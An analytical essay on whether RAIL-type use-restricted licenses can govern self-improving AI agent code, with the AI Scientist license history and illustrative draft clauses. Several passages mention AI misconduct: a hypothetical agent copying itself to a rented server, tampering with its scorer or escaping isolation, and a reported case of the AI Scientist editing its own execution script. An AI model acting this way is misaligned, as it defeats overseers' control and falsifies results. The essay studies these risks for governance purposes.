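# Use-restricted open licenses and the control of self-improving AI agent code

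## Software licenses, use restrictions and self-improving agents

A use-restricted open license lets anyone copy, change and share AI code or a trained model free of charge, but forbids certain uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which a group of computer scientists and a lawyer began publishing in 2019. They had surveillance, faked video, health insurance and crime prediction in mind, and their first lists of forbidden uses did not include experiments in which an AI agent rewrites its own code or builds its successor. A developer who publishes the code for such an agent could add these experiments to the list, but it is unclear how much that would achieve.

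### Copyright and the kinds of license

Such terms have force because copyright covers code from the moment someone writes it. *No License*, a help page for programmers, explains that if a work carries no license, nobody but the author may copy, distribute or modify it without risking a lawsuit. Publishing the code on GitHub, a site where developers share code, changes this only slightly. GitHub's terms of service let other users view a public repository and fork it, which means making a separate copy that they can develop on their own. These forks and any local copies still exist if the owner later makes the repository private, according to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*, so an author who regrets releasing an agent cannot withdraw the copies other people have made.

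A license is the owner's permission with terms attached. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020), which sets out the thinking behind RAIL, divides a license into four parts: a licensor who holds the rights, a licensee who receives permission, a description of the work, and any restrictions the licensor imposes. Commercial software licenses restricted use long before AI licenses did, for example by limiting a program to "internal use" or to particular countries. No public authority polices these terms, so the owner has to notice a violation and sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement.

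Open-source licenses differ in the conditions they impose. A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, requires little beyond keeping the copyright notice. The Open Source Initiative's copy of *The MIT License* allows anyone "to deal in the Software without restriction". A copyleft license also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same license. The Free Software Foundation's *The GNU General Public License, Version 3* (2007) states that the purpose is "to make sure it remains free software for all its users".

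A use-restricted license, unlike the other two kinds, limits what people do with the program once they have it. Under the RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2019), for example, the recipient agrees that the code "will not be used by You or any third party subject to Your control" for any listed purpose.

Developers cannot always choose freely among the three. Version 3 of the GPL bars anyone from adding restrictions to code released under it, so Contractor and colleagues concede that developers cannot add use restrictions to GPL code. Apache 2.0 lets people add new clauses when they release works based on the original. Anyone who wants to restrict how an agent is used must first check what other people's code it contains.

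### The Responsible AI Licenses

RAIL had a forerunner of sorts in the license for JSON, a widely used format for exchanging data, which added one sentence to the usual permissive text: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues object that most users can convince themselves they are doing no evil. RAIL instead names the particular uses it prohibits.

*Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (Mcduff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the proposal for such licenses to 2018. The RAIL Initiative is the volunteer group that looks after them. Its founders, who included researchers at Google, Microsoft and IBM, had met through the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the main professional society for computer scientists. They spent most of a year talking with Christopher Hines, a patent lawyer, who then drafted two licenses, one for end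 users and one for source code. VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI* reported that the founders were aiming first at researchers who publish papers and source code at the large machine learning conferences. The initiative dates its founding to 2019, and version 1.0 of the source-code license is dated February 12 of that year.

In 2022 the initiative helped write a license for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters from the BigScience research workshop. The license restricts uses of the model and anything derived from it, but not of the underlying source code, because BigScience had obtained that code under ordinary open source terms. Since use restrictions could now apply to only some parts of an AI system, people needed a way to tell which parts were restricted.

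The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a post of August 2022, supplied the names. A license counts as a RAIL if it restricts certain uses and if it also contains a flow-down requirement, a term obliging anyone who redistributes the work, or something derived from it, to bind the next recipient to at least the same restrictions. A suffix then identifies what the restrictions cover:

| Suffix | What the use restrictions cover |
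|---|---|
| D | Data used to train a model |
| A | Applications: executable software, including remote access through a programming interface |
| M | The model itself, meaning its trained weights and saved checkpoints |
| S | Source code and scripts |

The letters combine in that order, so a RAIL-MS restricts uses of both a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the work, and anything they make from it, on whatever terms they choose, provided those terms keep the restrictions. The relevant form for an agent's code would be OpenRAIL-S.

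The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* compares the flow-down requirement to copyleft. The comparison is only partly accurate, because copyleft requires the whole license to be passed on with the work, while an OpenRAIL requires this only of the restrictions. In the FAQ's example, a company that fine-tunes a model into a chatbot may sell it under a commercial license as long as that license repeats the forbidden uses. OpenRAIL-S also doesn't require anyone to disclose source code, unlike the GNU Affero GPL, a well-known copyleft license. Someone who privately modifies an agent under OpenRAIL-S therefore doesn't have to show anyone the changes, so a violation could go unnoticed if the forbidden use is itself a kind of modification. The initiative says its licenses are not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which excludes limits on use.

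The founders' case for use-restricted licenses starts with the weakness of the alternatives. Contractor and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which principles such as transparency and fairness appeared in 73 to 86 percent. Companies and institutes largely agreed on what they ought to do, but compliance was voluntary. Danish Contractor, a cofounder who then worked at IBM Research, told VentureBeat that such guidelines were "fruitless" in the legal world. Statutes are binding, but Contractor and colleagues argue that they lag behind the software because they require long deliberation by policymakers who often have no direct experience of computer science.

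A license requires no such deliberation. The developer writes the clauses, based on their own view of how easily someone could repurpose the system. One of the paper's sample clauses forbids using a weather model to make forecasts outside the northeastern United States, because its training data came from that region and it performs very poorly elsewhere. A legislature is unlikely to pass a rule that specific, but the people who trained the model can write it in a sentence. In an older version of its *FAQ*, the RAIL Initiative answered the objection that nobody agrees on what "responsible" means by saying it aimed only for developers to "retain some leverage" over how others use their work.

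This is private governance, in which the rules come from owners and contracts instead of the state. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a member of the initiative, uses the phrase "decentralized control of AI" in the subtitle of his 2023 column *Responsible AI Licenses*. Hines described the project to VentureBeat as an attempt to "control behavior using the legal mechanism of intellectual property rights and contract law", and expected several legal challenges.

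Licenses depend on private enforcement, as Contractor and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper. An independent developer who posts code on GitHub is badly placed to take on a large corporation that ignores the terms. The developer may never learn of the violation, although a license can require audits or periodic reports. Unenforced licenses could even worsen what critics call ethics washing, professing principles without acting on them. Contractor and colleagues therefore put some of their hope in deterrence. Corporate lawyers review a software license before engineers may use the software, and a firm that wants to avoid litigation will often comply. That seems right for companies with legal departments. There is much less reason to expect restraint from one person working alone at home, and a self-improvement experiment can be small enough for one person to run.

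### Self-improvement experiments

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In a self-improvement experiment, the agent modifies its own scaffold, or designs or trains a successor. It tests each change, keeps the ones that score better, and repeats the process.

A small program called autoresearch is a working example of the loop. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released it in March 2026. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to the program, the agent edits a single file that holds the design and training settings of a small language model. The computer trains the model for exactly five minutes, then scores it in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from its training. A lower score is better. The change stays if the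 score improves, and otherwise the file reverts to its previous version. The program runs about twelve experiments an hour, or around a hundred overnight, with nobody watching.

*An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* calls autoresearch "the most stripped-down working instance" of recursive self-improvement that a person can run. This slightly overstates the case, because the model that improves overnight is small and the agent proposing the changes is normally a much stronger commercial system, so the gains do not improve the next proposal. A closed loop, in which the improved system proposes the changes, would still use the same steps and ingredients.

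A self-improving agent needs scaffold code, a model and computing power. With autoresearch, each comes from a different source. Karpathy released the code under the MIT license, so anyone may use it for any purpose. The model can be "Claude, Codex, whatever", according to Reliable Data Engineering, a site that described the release. The program also needs one NVIDIA graphics processor, and HackerNoon's *I Let Karpathy's Autoresearch Agent Run Overnight* describes using one through a cloud service.

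A license on the scaffold does not cover the model or the processor. The model comes under its own license or its provider's terms of service, and the processor under a contract with whoever rents it out. A company that runs an online service can cut off a customer without going to court, and Contractor and colleagues observe that this may be an easier way to enforce restrictions than litigation, which is slow and expensive. A model provider or a cloud company could stop an experiment while it is running, but the author of a scaffold that people download ordinarily could not.

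The scaffold may also be the easiest ingredient to replace. Copyright protects the code as written but not the idea of the loop, and all of autoresearch fits in three files. Someone who disliked the license terms on a program that small could write their own version. More elaborate agents would take more work to reproduce, so their licenses would be harder to avoid.

In early December 2026, limits on self-improvement were still proposals in the United States, so developers could not leave the matter to legislators. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on advanced AI before Congress and call one of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, the first to tackle recursive self-improvement directly. The state laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating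 the Frontier* (2026). A developer worried about what others might do with an agent can withhold the code, as OpenAI at first did with the training code and full weights of its language model GPT-2, or publish it with terms attached.

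## The Responsible AI Source Code License applied to a self-improvement experiment

A developer who publishes an agent with terms attached can use an existing license. The RAIL Initiative issued version 1.0 of its Responsible AI Source Code License in February 2019 and version 1.1 in November 2022. The two texts are nearly identical, and neither mentions agents.

### The license text

Anyone who accesses or uses the software accepts the license terms by doing so, without signing anything. In return, each contributor grants a free, worldwide copyright license to reproduce the code, prepare derivative works and distribute both. In US copyright law, a derivative work is a new work based on an earlier protected one, and a modified scaffold would normally qualify. So the license expressly allows people to change an agent, whether they edit the code by hand or have the agent do it.

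The ban on listed uses covers the code and anything derived from it, and the list has four groups:

- *Surveillance.* The license forbids detecting or inferring a person's legally protected characteristics, or features of their identity such as name, address, religion, employment history or location "at any geographical level". Software may infer age and medical conditions to improve accessibility, but nobody may store that data without the licensor's permission.
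- *Computer-generated media.* Realistic fake audio or video of people and events must carry a caption, watermark or metadata that marks it as generated.
- *Health care.* Forbidden uses include predicting who will file an insurance claim, setting premiums, denying claims, and diagnosing a medical condition without human oversight.
- *Crime.* Eight overlapping clauses forbid predicting who will commit a crime or who is a criminal, several of them with particular attention to faces.

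These restrictions are worded as a promise, beginning with "You agree that". Newer RAIL texts instead make the copyright grant depend on compliance. This difference can determine whether a breach is also copyright infringement.

Version 1.1 of the RAIL Initiative's license adds one clause, a flow-down requirement. Clause 3.3 requires distributors to write the use restrictions into any agreement that governs the code or works derived from it, notify later users, and require them to comply. Version 1.0 required distributors only to include a complete copy of the license. The new clause is loosely drafted, since it applies to "the Work", a term the license never defines. It also doesn't specify who may sue whom. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, raises this issue about a related license for models. In Mitchell's example, BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and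 someone uses the improved version to harass a stranger online. It is unclear whether the stranger, the company or BigScience would have a claim.

Section 4 gives the licensor drastic remedies on paper. After a restricted use, the licensor may end the license, disable the code through "pre-installed or then installed disabling instructions", and take possession of every copy without notice. It may also require the user to destroy all copies and certify this in writing, and may post a notice of the violation online for a year. Both versions say this notice states that the license "was violated by the Licensor", presumably meaning the licensee, an error that went uncorrected for almost four years.

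However, Section 4 applies only to restricted uses. Someone who publishes a fork without the restrictions has broken clause 3.3 but has not used the code for surveillance or any other restricted purpose. The licensor would need to use ordinary legal remedies against that person, which Section 4 reserves.

The remaining terms protect the people who wrote the code. The code comes "as is", users alone must judge whether it suits their purpose, and contributors owe them no damages. The license also sets out no compensation for outsiders, such as a stranger whose server an agent damaged.

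The RAIL Initiative also recommends that developers mention the license in every file, and preferably in every function. This is sensible for an ordinary project, but a self-rewriting agent can delete the mention along with anything else in the file.

### The licenses for published research

The RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* offers a newer set of licenses for researchers who publish papers. Two cover source code, AI Pubs OpenRAIL-S and AI Pubs Research-Use RAIL-S, and a matching pair covers models. The research-use versions, unlike the open ones, allow use only for research. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the field's large conferences, announced in April 2023 that researchers with accepted papers could release code and trained models under these terms (*RAIL License*, 2023). They could also still choose MIT or any other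 license.

The initiative justifies a research-use type by saying that, when only researchers use the work, "some of the usage restrictions can be safely relaxed". This is reasonable for a face-analysis model, which does far less harm when a lab studies its errors than when police use it. The reasoning fits self-improvement poorly, because the experiment itself is the hazard and a university lab is a likely place to run one. A research-only term would stop a company from selling the agent but would let the lab continue the experiment.

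### One overnight run

Suppose a university group downloads a coding agent that its author released under version 1.1 of the license. One evening the group starts the agent on a lab machine with an open internet connection and leaves it running unattended overnight. The agent's task is to rewrite its own scaffold, score each new version on a set of programming problems, and keep the versions that do better. By morning it has tried eighty versions, read documentation and discussion threads, and installed packages.

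| Part of the license | Does the run break it? |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | No. The group accepted the terms by using the code. |
| Grant | No. It permits derivative works, and the new scaffolds are derivative works. |
| Surveillance | Arguably, if the agent worked out something about a person from a web page. |
| Computer-generated media | No. The agent made no realistic audio or video. |
| Health care | No. |
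| Crime | No. |
| Passing on the terms | Not yet. The duty begins when the group shares a version. |

The only doubtful entry comes from the internet connection. While looking for a bug fix, the agent may have noted that the person answering a question works for the company that maintains the library. That is an inference about where someone works, and the surveillance clause has no exception for trivial or public facts. The group would answer that it used the agent to improve a scaffold, not "to" infer anyone's identity. The group is probably right, but this has no bearing on whether the run was safe.

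The result hardly changes if the run goes badly. The agent might copy itself to a rented server to keep running after the lab machine shuts down, or it might tamper with the script that scores it. Neither act falls within any of the four groups. The license also has no general ban on illegal use, so even an agent that broke into another computer would not be a restricted use of the code.

### The catalog of standard clauses

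Later RAIL licenses list more restrictions. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) reduced 77 clauses from seven licenses then in use, including AI Pubs RAIL, BigScience OpenRAIL and Llama 2, to 22 distinct restrictions. None of the 22 mentions self-modification, autonomous replication or the training of a successor.

The RAIL Initiative then built a tool that assembles licenses from a fixed set of options. According to the initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator*, a developer picks a license type and what it will cover, adds restrictions, and exports the text. Daniel McDuff, who co-chairs the initiative, told VentureBeat that developers who write their own terms can be "unsure whether it would be enforceable, whether it has holes in it".

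*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) prints the menu's 25 clauses in full. Ten are mandatory in every license, and the other fifteen are optional. They cover discrimination, disinformation, legal decisions, privacy, health, military use and a few other matters. Again, none mentions self-modification, replication or successor training.

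McDuff and colleagues report that people had made 308 licenses with the tool by May 2025 and that nearly half of these covered source code, so a lack of interest in licensing code does not explain the omission. On average, users chose fewer restrictions for source code than for models. The optional clause on deception appeared in 25 percent of licenses, the one on illegal use in 23 percent and the one on malware in 19 percent. The tool's makers drew the menu of clauses from existing licenses, which mostly covered models, so it reflects what people feared from text and image generators.

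Some of the 25 clauses cover things an agent might do during a self-improvement run. One mandatory clause forbids autonomous interaction with a person, in text or audio, without disclosure and consent. An agent that emailed a library's maintainer for help would break it unless the maintainer had first been told that an AI was writing and had agreed. Another mandatory clause forbids fully automated decisions that create a binding obligation between entities, so an agent that rented a server would probably break it. An agent would break neither clause by copying itself to a second machine the university already owned. The optional clauses on illegal use and malware would cover a break-in if the developer had selected them.

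One kind of RAIL prohibits all self-rewriting, though by accident. The license that ccBT (2025) generated for its application, model and source code is a plain RAIL, not an OpenRAIL. It bars recipients from creating derivatives, which it defines to include every modified version. An agent under these terms would breach the license the first time it edited its own code, even if it only corrected a typo. Human users couldn't fix or extend the agent either, so a developer who chose this license would give up most of the reasons for publishing the code.

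Developers can also write their own restrictions. The *CARSO Adapted RAIL-M License* cuts the list to four items: discrimination, illegal use, unaccredited medical advice and deception. The RAIL Initiative tells developers that no list covers every harmful use and that the choice of restrictions is theirs. One license it describes, OpenRAIL++-M, is a template with the restrictions left blank. The initiative advises people to consult a legal expert before they change the standard wording, and it invites users of the generator to report missing restrictions. A developer could therefore write a clause on self-improvement, or someone could suggest one to the initiative.

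### Blocking AGI work by accident

*Responsible AI License*, a post on the forum of Numenta, a company that bases AI software on theories of the brain, argues that the 2019 license "would prevent the development of AGI systems in many ways". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle most of the intellectual work people do. The license's surveillance and crime clauses restrict the classification of people, which an AGI would do constantly as it talked to them and learned about the world. The post adds that society should first apply such rules to existing human organizations, especially in health care. After reading the license on video for an hour, the author decided not to suggest it for Numenta's projects.

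The literal text partly supports this reading. The surveillance clause has no exception for consent, so even a household assistant that learned its owner's name could be in breach. But this reading assumes that everything a system learns is a purpose for which somebody uses the code, and a court might well interpret the clause more narrowly because of its heading, "Surveillance".

Even on the stricter reading, the license would hinder AGI work unevenly. It would stop a friendly home robot from recognizing the family but would not restrict an agent that rewrote itself and processed only code. A developer who hoped to slow down dangerous research could not rely on clauses that apply only when a system encounters people. Overbroad wording can also make a license unworkable, and a researcher who finds it so will choose another one, as the Numenta author did.

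### A license meant to spread safety practices

In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak propose using a software license to influence AGI development. They take the GPL as their model because its copyleft terms follow code through any number of copies. AI researchers build heavily on one another's code and models, and they release almost all of it under permissive licenses. Vendrov and Kozak argue that if most of them instead used a license that bound everyone downstream to safety practices, the first AGI would be more likely to follow those practices.

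Their suggested clauses vary a good deal in ambition:

- Anyone who builds on the code must publish the results under the same license or a stricter one.
- Developers commit to an outside audit, or to some other form of transparency.
- They follow a fixed list of practices, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws.
- Before releasing a model, they show it to an outside safety researcher or give the community a week's warning.
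- A company that becomes extremely successful shares part of its earnings.
- Developers stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and start helping it, a commitment borrowed from OpenAI's charter.

Self-modification isn't on this list either. The audit and the fixed practices come closest to covering it, because whoever wrote their details could include rules for isolating an experiment. The duty to consult before release would come too late for the university group, whose agent was on the internet all night when nobody planned to release it.

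Vendrov and Kozak also considered how to keep the license's terms current, since many safety measures do not exist yet. One option was for the latest version of the license to govern all code released under earlier versions, but they expected this to hurt adoption, perhaps so much that it would be impractical. A milder term in BigScience's licenses met similar resistance. It required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of a model, in case an older one had a serious fault. Some people objected that they might have to pay for every update, including bad ones, and according to the RAIL Initiative, OpenRAIL++-M dropped the requirement.

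The post suggests that a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy decide whether someone has broken the license, perhaps with help from an automated benchmark, and with the courts as a last resort. If a violation were drastic, participants might all suspend publication of work that builds on the licensed code. Vendrov and Kozak concede that lawsuits would not deter governments.

The replies focused on whether companies would accept such a license. One commenter argued that large companies carefully avoid GPL code and write closed versions of whatever they need, and that the big technology companies have the data and engineers to do the same in AI. One of the post's authors answered that the GPL threatens a company's ability to keep software proprietary, whereas most of the safety clauses would "at most impose some small overhead". The commenter admitted generalizing too quickly,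 and added that even a toothless license would put a reminder about safety at the top of every repository.

That answer works for clauses that are easy to follow, such as a week's notice, but less well for limits on self-improvement. A program like autoresearch is attractive because it runs unattended, and a rule that a person must approve each step would remove that advantage. A company that wanted to run those experiments would have good reason to write its own scaffold. Another commenter saw promise in the idea but doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a lawyer to judge whether an employer was obeying them.

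### A draft clause

The existing licenses offer a pattern for such a clause, which is to forbid an activity unless somebody supervises it. The source code license bans medical diagnosis only where there is no human oversight, and the generator's medical clause makes an exception for internal research "with independent and accountable oversight". The following wording, which is an illustration and not legal advice, applies the pattern to self-improvement.

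> **Illustrative draft A.** You will not use the Software or any derivative work of it to run an AI agent that modifies its own code, or designs or trains a successor, and keeps the changes that score better, unless (a) the run is isolated from outside computer systems and (b) a person approves each change before it takes effect.

The university group would clearly be in breach. Its agent had the open internet, and nobody approved anything until morning. Other cases are much harder to decide, partly because the important words are vague:

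- *"Isolated."* Many scaffolds send requests over the internet to a language model that a company hosts. Read strictly, the draft bans all such agents from self-improvement runs, however careful the experimenters are.
- *"Takes effect."* The agent must run a change to find out its score. If that counts as taking effect, a person has to approve all eighty versions during the night. If a change takes effect only when it leaves the test machine, the agent can work unattended until morning.
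- *"Its own code."* An agent can improve by rewriting its instructions or the notes it keeps between sessions. Some lawyers would call these code and others would not.
- *"Approves."* Someone who clicks "accept" eighty times over breakfast has arguably approved each change.

The draft would also cover ordinary work. Programmers have long used automatic tuning, in which a program tries many settings and keeps the best. If a language model proposes settings for the next version of a spam filter that the same agent uses, someone could call that filter a successor. A clearer case is a coding agent that fixes bugs in its own repository, because it modifies its own code and keeps the changes that pass the tests, which are a kind of score. Its developers would breach the draft if the tests ran on a laptop with an internet connection, even if they reviewed every fix before release.

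The coding agent differs from the university's agent in one useful respect. Its developers review a fix, merge it and start the new version themselves. In the overnight run, each improved version goes straight on to produce the next one. A narrower draft can use that difference:

> **Illustrative draft B.** You will not use the Software, or any derivative work of it, to run an AI agent whose modified version makes further modifications without a person starting it, unless (a) every version runs on a machine that can connect only to the provider of the agent's language model and (b) a person reads the changes before any version runs elsewhere.

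Draft B does not restrict the spam filter, or the coding agent as long as people start each new version of the agent. It also resolves two of the questions about wording, because it names the one connection allowed and permits unapproved versions to run inside the test machine. The university group would still be in breach because its machine had open internet access, but it could lawfully repeat the experiment if it blocked that access.

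Draft B's narrower wording does not cover some runs that draft A would have covered. Draft B would not apply to an agent that spent a month training a much stronger successor without modifying itself. It also would not apply if experimenters had an employee press a key to start each new version without looking at it.

Some dangerous runs would comply with either draft or fall outside both. A capable agent might escape through a security flaw in a test machine that the group had isolated in good faith. A person might read several thousand lines of changes, fail to understand them, and release the result. Someone who wrote a new scaffold from scratch would not be bound by either draft. The licensor would also find little evidence of a run on a private machine. Automated scanning can locate licensed code, but McDuff and colleagues note that it may be less good at detecting how people use the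 code.

Adding either draft to the source code license would create another difficulty. Section 4 allows the licensor to disable the software after a forbidden use, but a properly isolated machine cannot receive outside instructions. The author could build an off switch into the scaffold beforehand, but the agent could rewrite it.

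## The AI Scientist: research-automation code that changed license

At least one developer has put RAIL-type terms on an agent that does AI research. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the code of its AI Scientist in 2024 under Apache 2.0. It later moved the code to a RAIL-derived license that requires users to disclose the use of AI in papers the system produces. By then others had copied the code under the old terms.

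### How the system works

The AI Scientist produces complete machine-learning papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes four phases. The system first proposes research ideas, searches an online index of papers, and discards any idea that too closely resembles existing work. It then writes and runs the code for its experiments. Next, it writes the paper, including plots and citations. Finally, a companion program called the Automated Reviewer grades the paper using a large conference's reviewer guidelines.

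The first version starts from a template, a small working experiment that a person wrote. The second, AI Scientist-v2, writes its own starting code and tries many variants in parallel. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising variant to start the next stage from. A full run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three papers generated by the second version of The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage but had not edited the papers. One paper received an average reviewer score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's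 standard.

This process resembles a self-improvement experiment, because the system edits code, scores the result and builds on the best version. However, it usually edits an experiment's code rather than its own scaffold, and the models it trains are far smaller than the ones it runs on. When Sakana AI first announced the system, however, it reported that the AI Scientist sometimes modified and launched its own execution script to increase its chance of success. Users can also write new templates, so someone could make agent scaffolds the subject of the research.

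### The license history

When Sakana released the code in 2024, the repository listed its license as Apache 2.0. A 2026 copy of the README instead names "The AI Scientist Source Code License", which it describes as a derivative of RAIL that requires disclosing the use of AI in any resulting paper. But Lu and colleagues published a code statement on March 25, 2026 that lists the repositories for both versions of The AI Scientist under Apache 2.0.

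Sakana does not seem to have announced the change. Sakana AI's post about the Nature paper refers to "our previous open-source releases" and does not mention a new license. Two other pages help to date it:

- Socket's *ai4s* shows a copy of the project that someone uploaded to npm, a public registry of software packages, and last updated on July 1, 2025. Its README has no license section and no disclosure duty.
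- Enterprise DNA's *AI Scientist*, an automated listing of GitHub data, gives December 19, 2025 as the date of the repository's last update. In November 2026 it still counted 330 days without a change.

Together they suggest that Sakana changed the license in the second half of 2025. The start of that period is less certain than the end, because whoever uploaded the npm copy may have used an old README.

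Nature received the manuscript on July 8, 2025 and accepted it the following February, so the conflict may have arisen because the code statement was correct when the team wrote it and nobody updated it before publication. This is only a guess, and several of the paper's contributors worked for Sakana and could have known of the license change. A copyright owner can also offer the same code under two licenses at once, though nothing suggests that Sakana meant to do this.

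Sources disagree even more about the second version's license. Sakana AI released the code in April 2025, according to its *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). The software developer Hoang Yell, in *AI Scientist-v2*, describes a custom license that requires disclosure. SourceForge's page for a mirror copy, *The AI Scientist-v2*, labels the project "MIT License". Counting the statement in Nature, the sources give three different licenses for the program. The SourceForge label is the weakest evidence because the site only hosts a copy.

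The license file that comes with a copy normally governs that copy. However, someone who relied on the Nature paper could argue that the code's developers had publicly said it was under Apache 2.0, and Sakana would find it awkward to sue that person.

The confusion also makes it less likely that corporate lawyers will read the license before engineers use the software, a safeguard RAIL's founders were counting on. A license database used for code scanning lists the RAIL Initiative's 2019 source code license as "Proprietary Free", a different category from permissive licenses. A company that found a RAIL derivative in the repository would probably send it for review, but one that relied on the license given by Nature or SourceForge might see no need to.

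### What the disclosure duty covers

The duty applies to what people publish and does not restrict how they run the system. Suppose a laboratory runs the AI Scientist overnight, unsupervised, on a machine with full internet access, and the system rewrites its own launch script and starts dozens of extra processes. The laboratory still meets the duty if it posts the resulting paper with a clear statement that an AI wrote it. A second laboratory that isolates the machine and has a person approve every experiment breaches the duty if it publishes its paper without that statement.

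Lu and colleagues worry that automated research could overwhelm peer review, inflate people's credentials, reuse ideas without credit, eliminate scientists' jobs, or lead to unethical or dangerous experiments. Disclosure helps most with inflated credentials, because readers learn that the named authors did not do the work themselves. It may also help reviewers decide how closely to check a paper. It does very little about dangerous experiments, because they have already happened by the time anyone writes the disclosure.

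The new license may also keep RAIL's standard clauses on surveillance, faked media, health care and crime, but these would not restrict how the system runs either.

The project gives safety advice as a warning, not as a license term. In the README that Socket reproduces, Sakana warns that the software runs code written by a language model, and that this code may use dangerous packages, access the web or start new processes. It asks users "to containerize and restrict web access appropriately", that is, to run the system in an isolated environment with limited internet access, and points them to a volunteer's container image. Yell reports a similar warning in the second version's README. Sakana therefore knew about the hazard and had a partial remedy, but it chose to make the label on the paper mandatory and leave isolation to the user's judgment.

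This choice is understandable, because a word like "appropriately" is too vague to enforce and the system normally searches the internet for earlier papers. The second version also downloads datasets. But a stricter term looks feasible. The isolation rule in draft B would let the machine connect only to the language model's provider. According to the README, users can skip the literature search, and Lu and colleagues explain that the second version can work with datasets stored on the user's own machine. Users would lose the automatic check for novelty and would have to find citations themselves.

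Sakana could therefore have required isolation without making the software useless. It would still have had no way to see whether users complied.

### Copies released before the change

A new license does not change the terms on copies people already have. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright license, so anyone who received the AI Scientist under those terms may keep using, modifying and sharing that version, including with people who have never agreed to the new license.

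A GitHub fork of *The AI Scientist* by the user ants17 still shows an older README, which has the safety warning but no requirement to disclose AI use. This README seems slightly older than the npm copy, because its list of user-contributed templates lacks one that the npm copy includes. If ants17 forked the project while it was under Apache 2.0, as seems likely, they could use that code to generate a paper and publish it without mentioning AI. A journal might object, but Sakana could not claim that they had broken the license.

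There are many such copies. Enterprise DNA counted 2,089 forks in November 2026. Some of these must date from after the change, but the count also excludes copies downloaded without forking. The official repository also normally keeps its earlier versions, so a user can retrieve the last one from before the change, with the license file it had then.

The new license therefore applies to some copies and not to others:

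| What someone uses | License terms | Must they disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy or fork made before the change | Apache 2.0 | No |
| A new copy of an old fork | Apache 2.0 | No |
| An old fork with Sakana's later changes added | Apache 2.0 for the old code, the new license for the additions | Yes, if they use the additions |
| The latest version from Sakana | The new license according to the README, Apache 2.0 according to Nature | Probably |
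| A new program based on the published method | Whatever its author chooses | No |

A restriction added later thus applies only to later versions, and it matters only if people want those versions. Users of the AI Scientist have little reason to want them. The repository had no updates in the eleven months after December 19, 2025, so a user who keeps an old copy misses only the changes Sakana made between the license change and that date.

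An old copy of the code can also improve as language models do. Lu and colleagues found that their own Automated Reviewer gave the system's papers higher scores when the system used newer models. According to the older README, a user can add support for a new model by editing one file. Someone with an Apache-licensed copy from 2024 could connect it to a much stronger model today and get better research without accepting any new terms from Sakana, though the model provider's terms might still restrict the work.

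A late restriction would have more effect on a project that was developing quickly, because users would have to accept the new terms to get bug fixes and new features, or else maintain the old code themselves. Even then, a developer worried about self-improvement would do better to restrict it in the first release, before any unrestricted copies exist. The developer would then have to write the clause before seeing what the agent does when other people use it.

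### Checking papers and checking experiments

A duty to disclose AI use is easier to check than a ban on a kind of experiment. Anyone can read a published paper and see whether it mentions AI. Most runs are private, so an outsider would need a laboratory's logs or a witness to find out whether it let an agent rewrite itself on a machine with open internet access.

Outsiders usually learn about a run because the person who ran it chooses to write about it. *AI Scientist in Practice* (Papoyan, 2025) describes using the system at the University of Siegen to take eight projects from idea to manuscript, and reports several critical limitations. If Papoyan had deleted the results, probably nobody else would have known about those runs. The disclosure duty would not have applied either, because there would have been no paper.

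But Sakana would have to show that the AI Scientist produced the paper, as well as that the paper lacks a disclosure, and this may not be clear from the text. Reviewers at the ICLR workshop knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI, but not which ones, and they still gave one of the three AI papers a score high enough for acceptance. The system makes characteristic mistakes, such as inaccurate citations and duplicate figures, but human authors make them too.

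Sakana AI says it watermarks all of its AI-generated papers and recommends that others do the same. This works for people who want to disclose their use of AI, but anyone with the source code can remove any part that adds a watermark, and anyone with the finished text can copy it into a new document.

Sakana would then have to show that the user was bound by the new license. Readers normally can't tell from a paper which copy of the software produced it. An author accused of hiding the AI's role could reply that they had used a fork from 2024, and Sakana would need evidence from the author's computer to prove otherwise. Someone trying to enforce a ban on experiments would face much the same difficulty.

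Publishers can also check disclosure, without going to court. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, guidance from an international committee of medical journal editors, advises journals to require authors to disclose AI assistance at submission. Authors should explain how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. A journal with this rule can question an author or reject a paper no matter which license covered the software. But The AI Scientist writes about machine learning, so conferences and journals in that field would need their own rules.

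Hosseini et al. (2025) previously supported mandatory disclosure of AI writing assistance, but they argue against it in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*. They say it is impractical, and perhaps impossible, to specify which parts of a text an AI wrote. They also fear that disclosure could increase bias against non-native English speakers.

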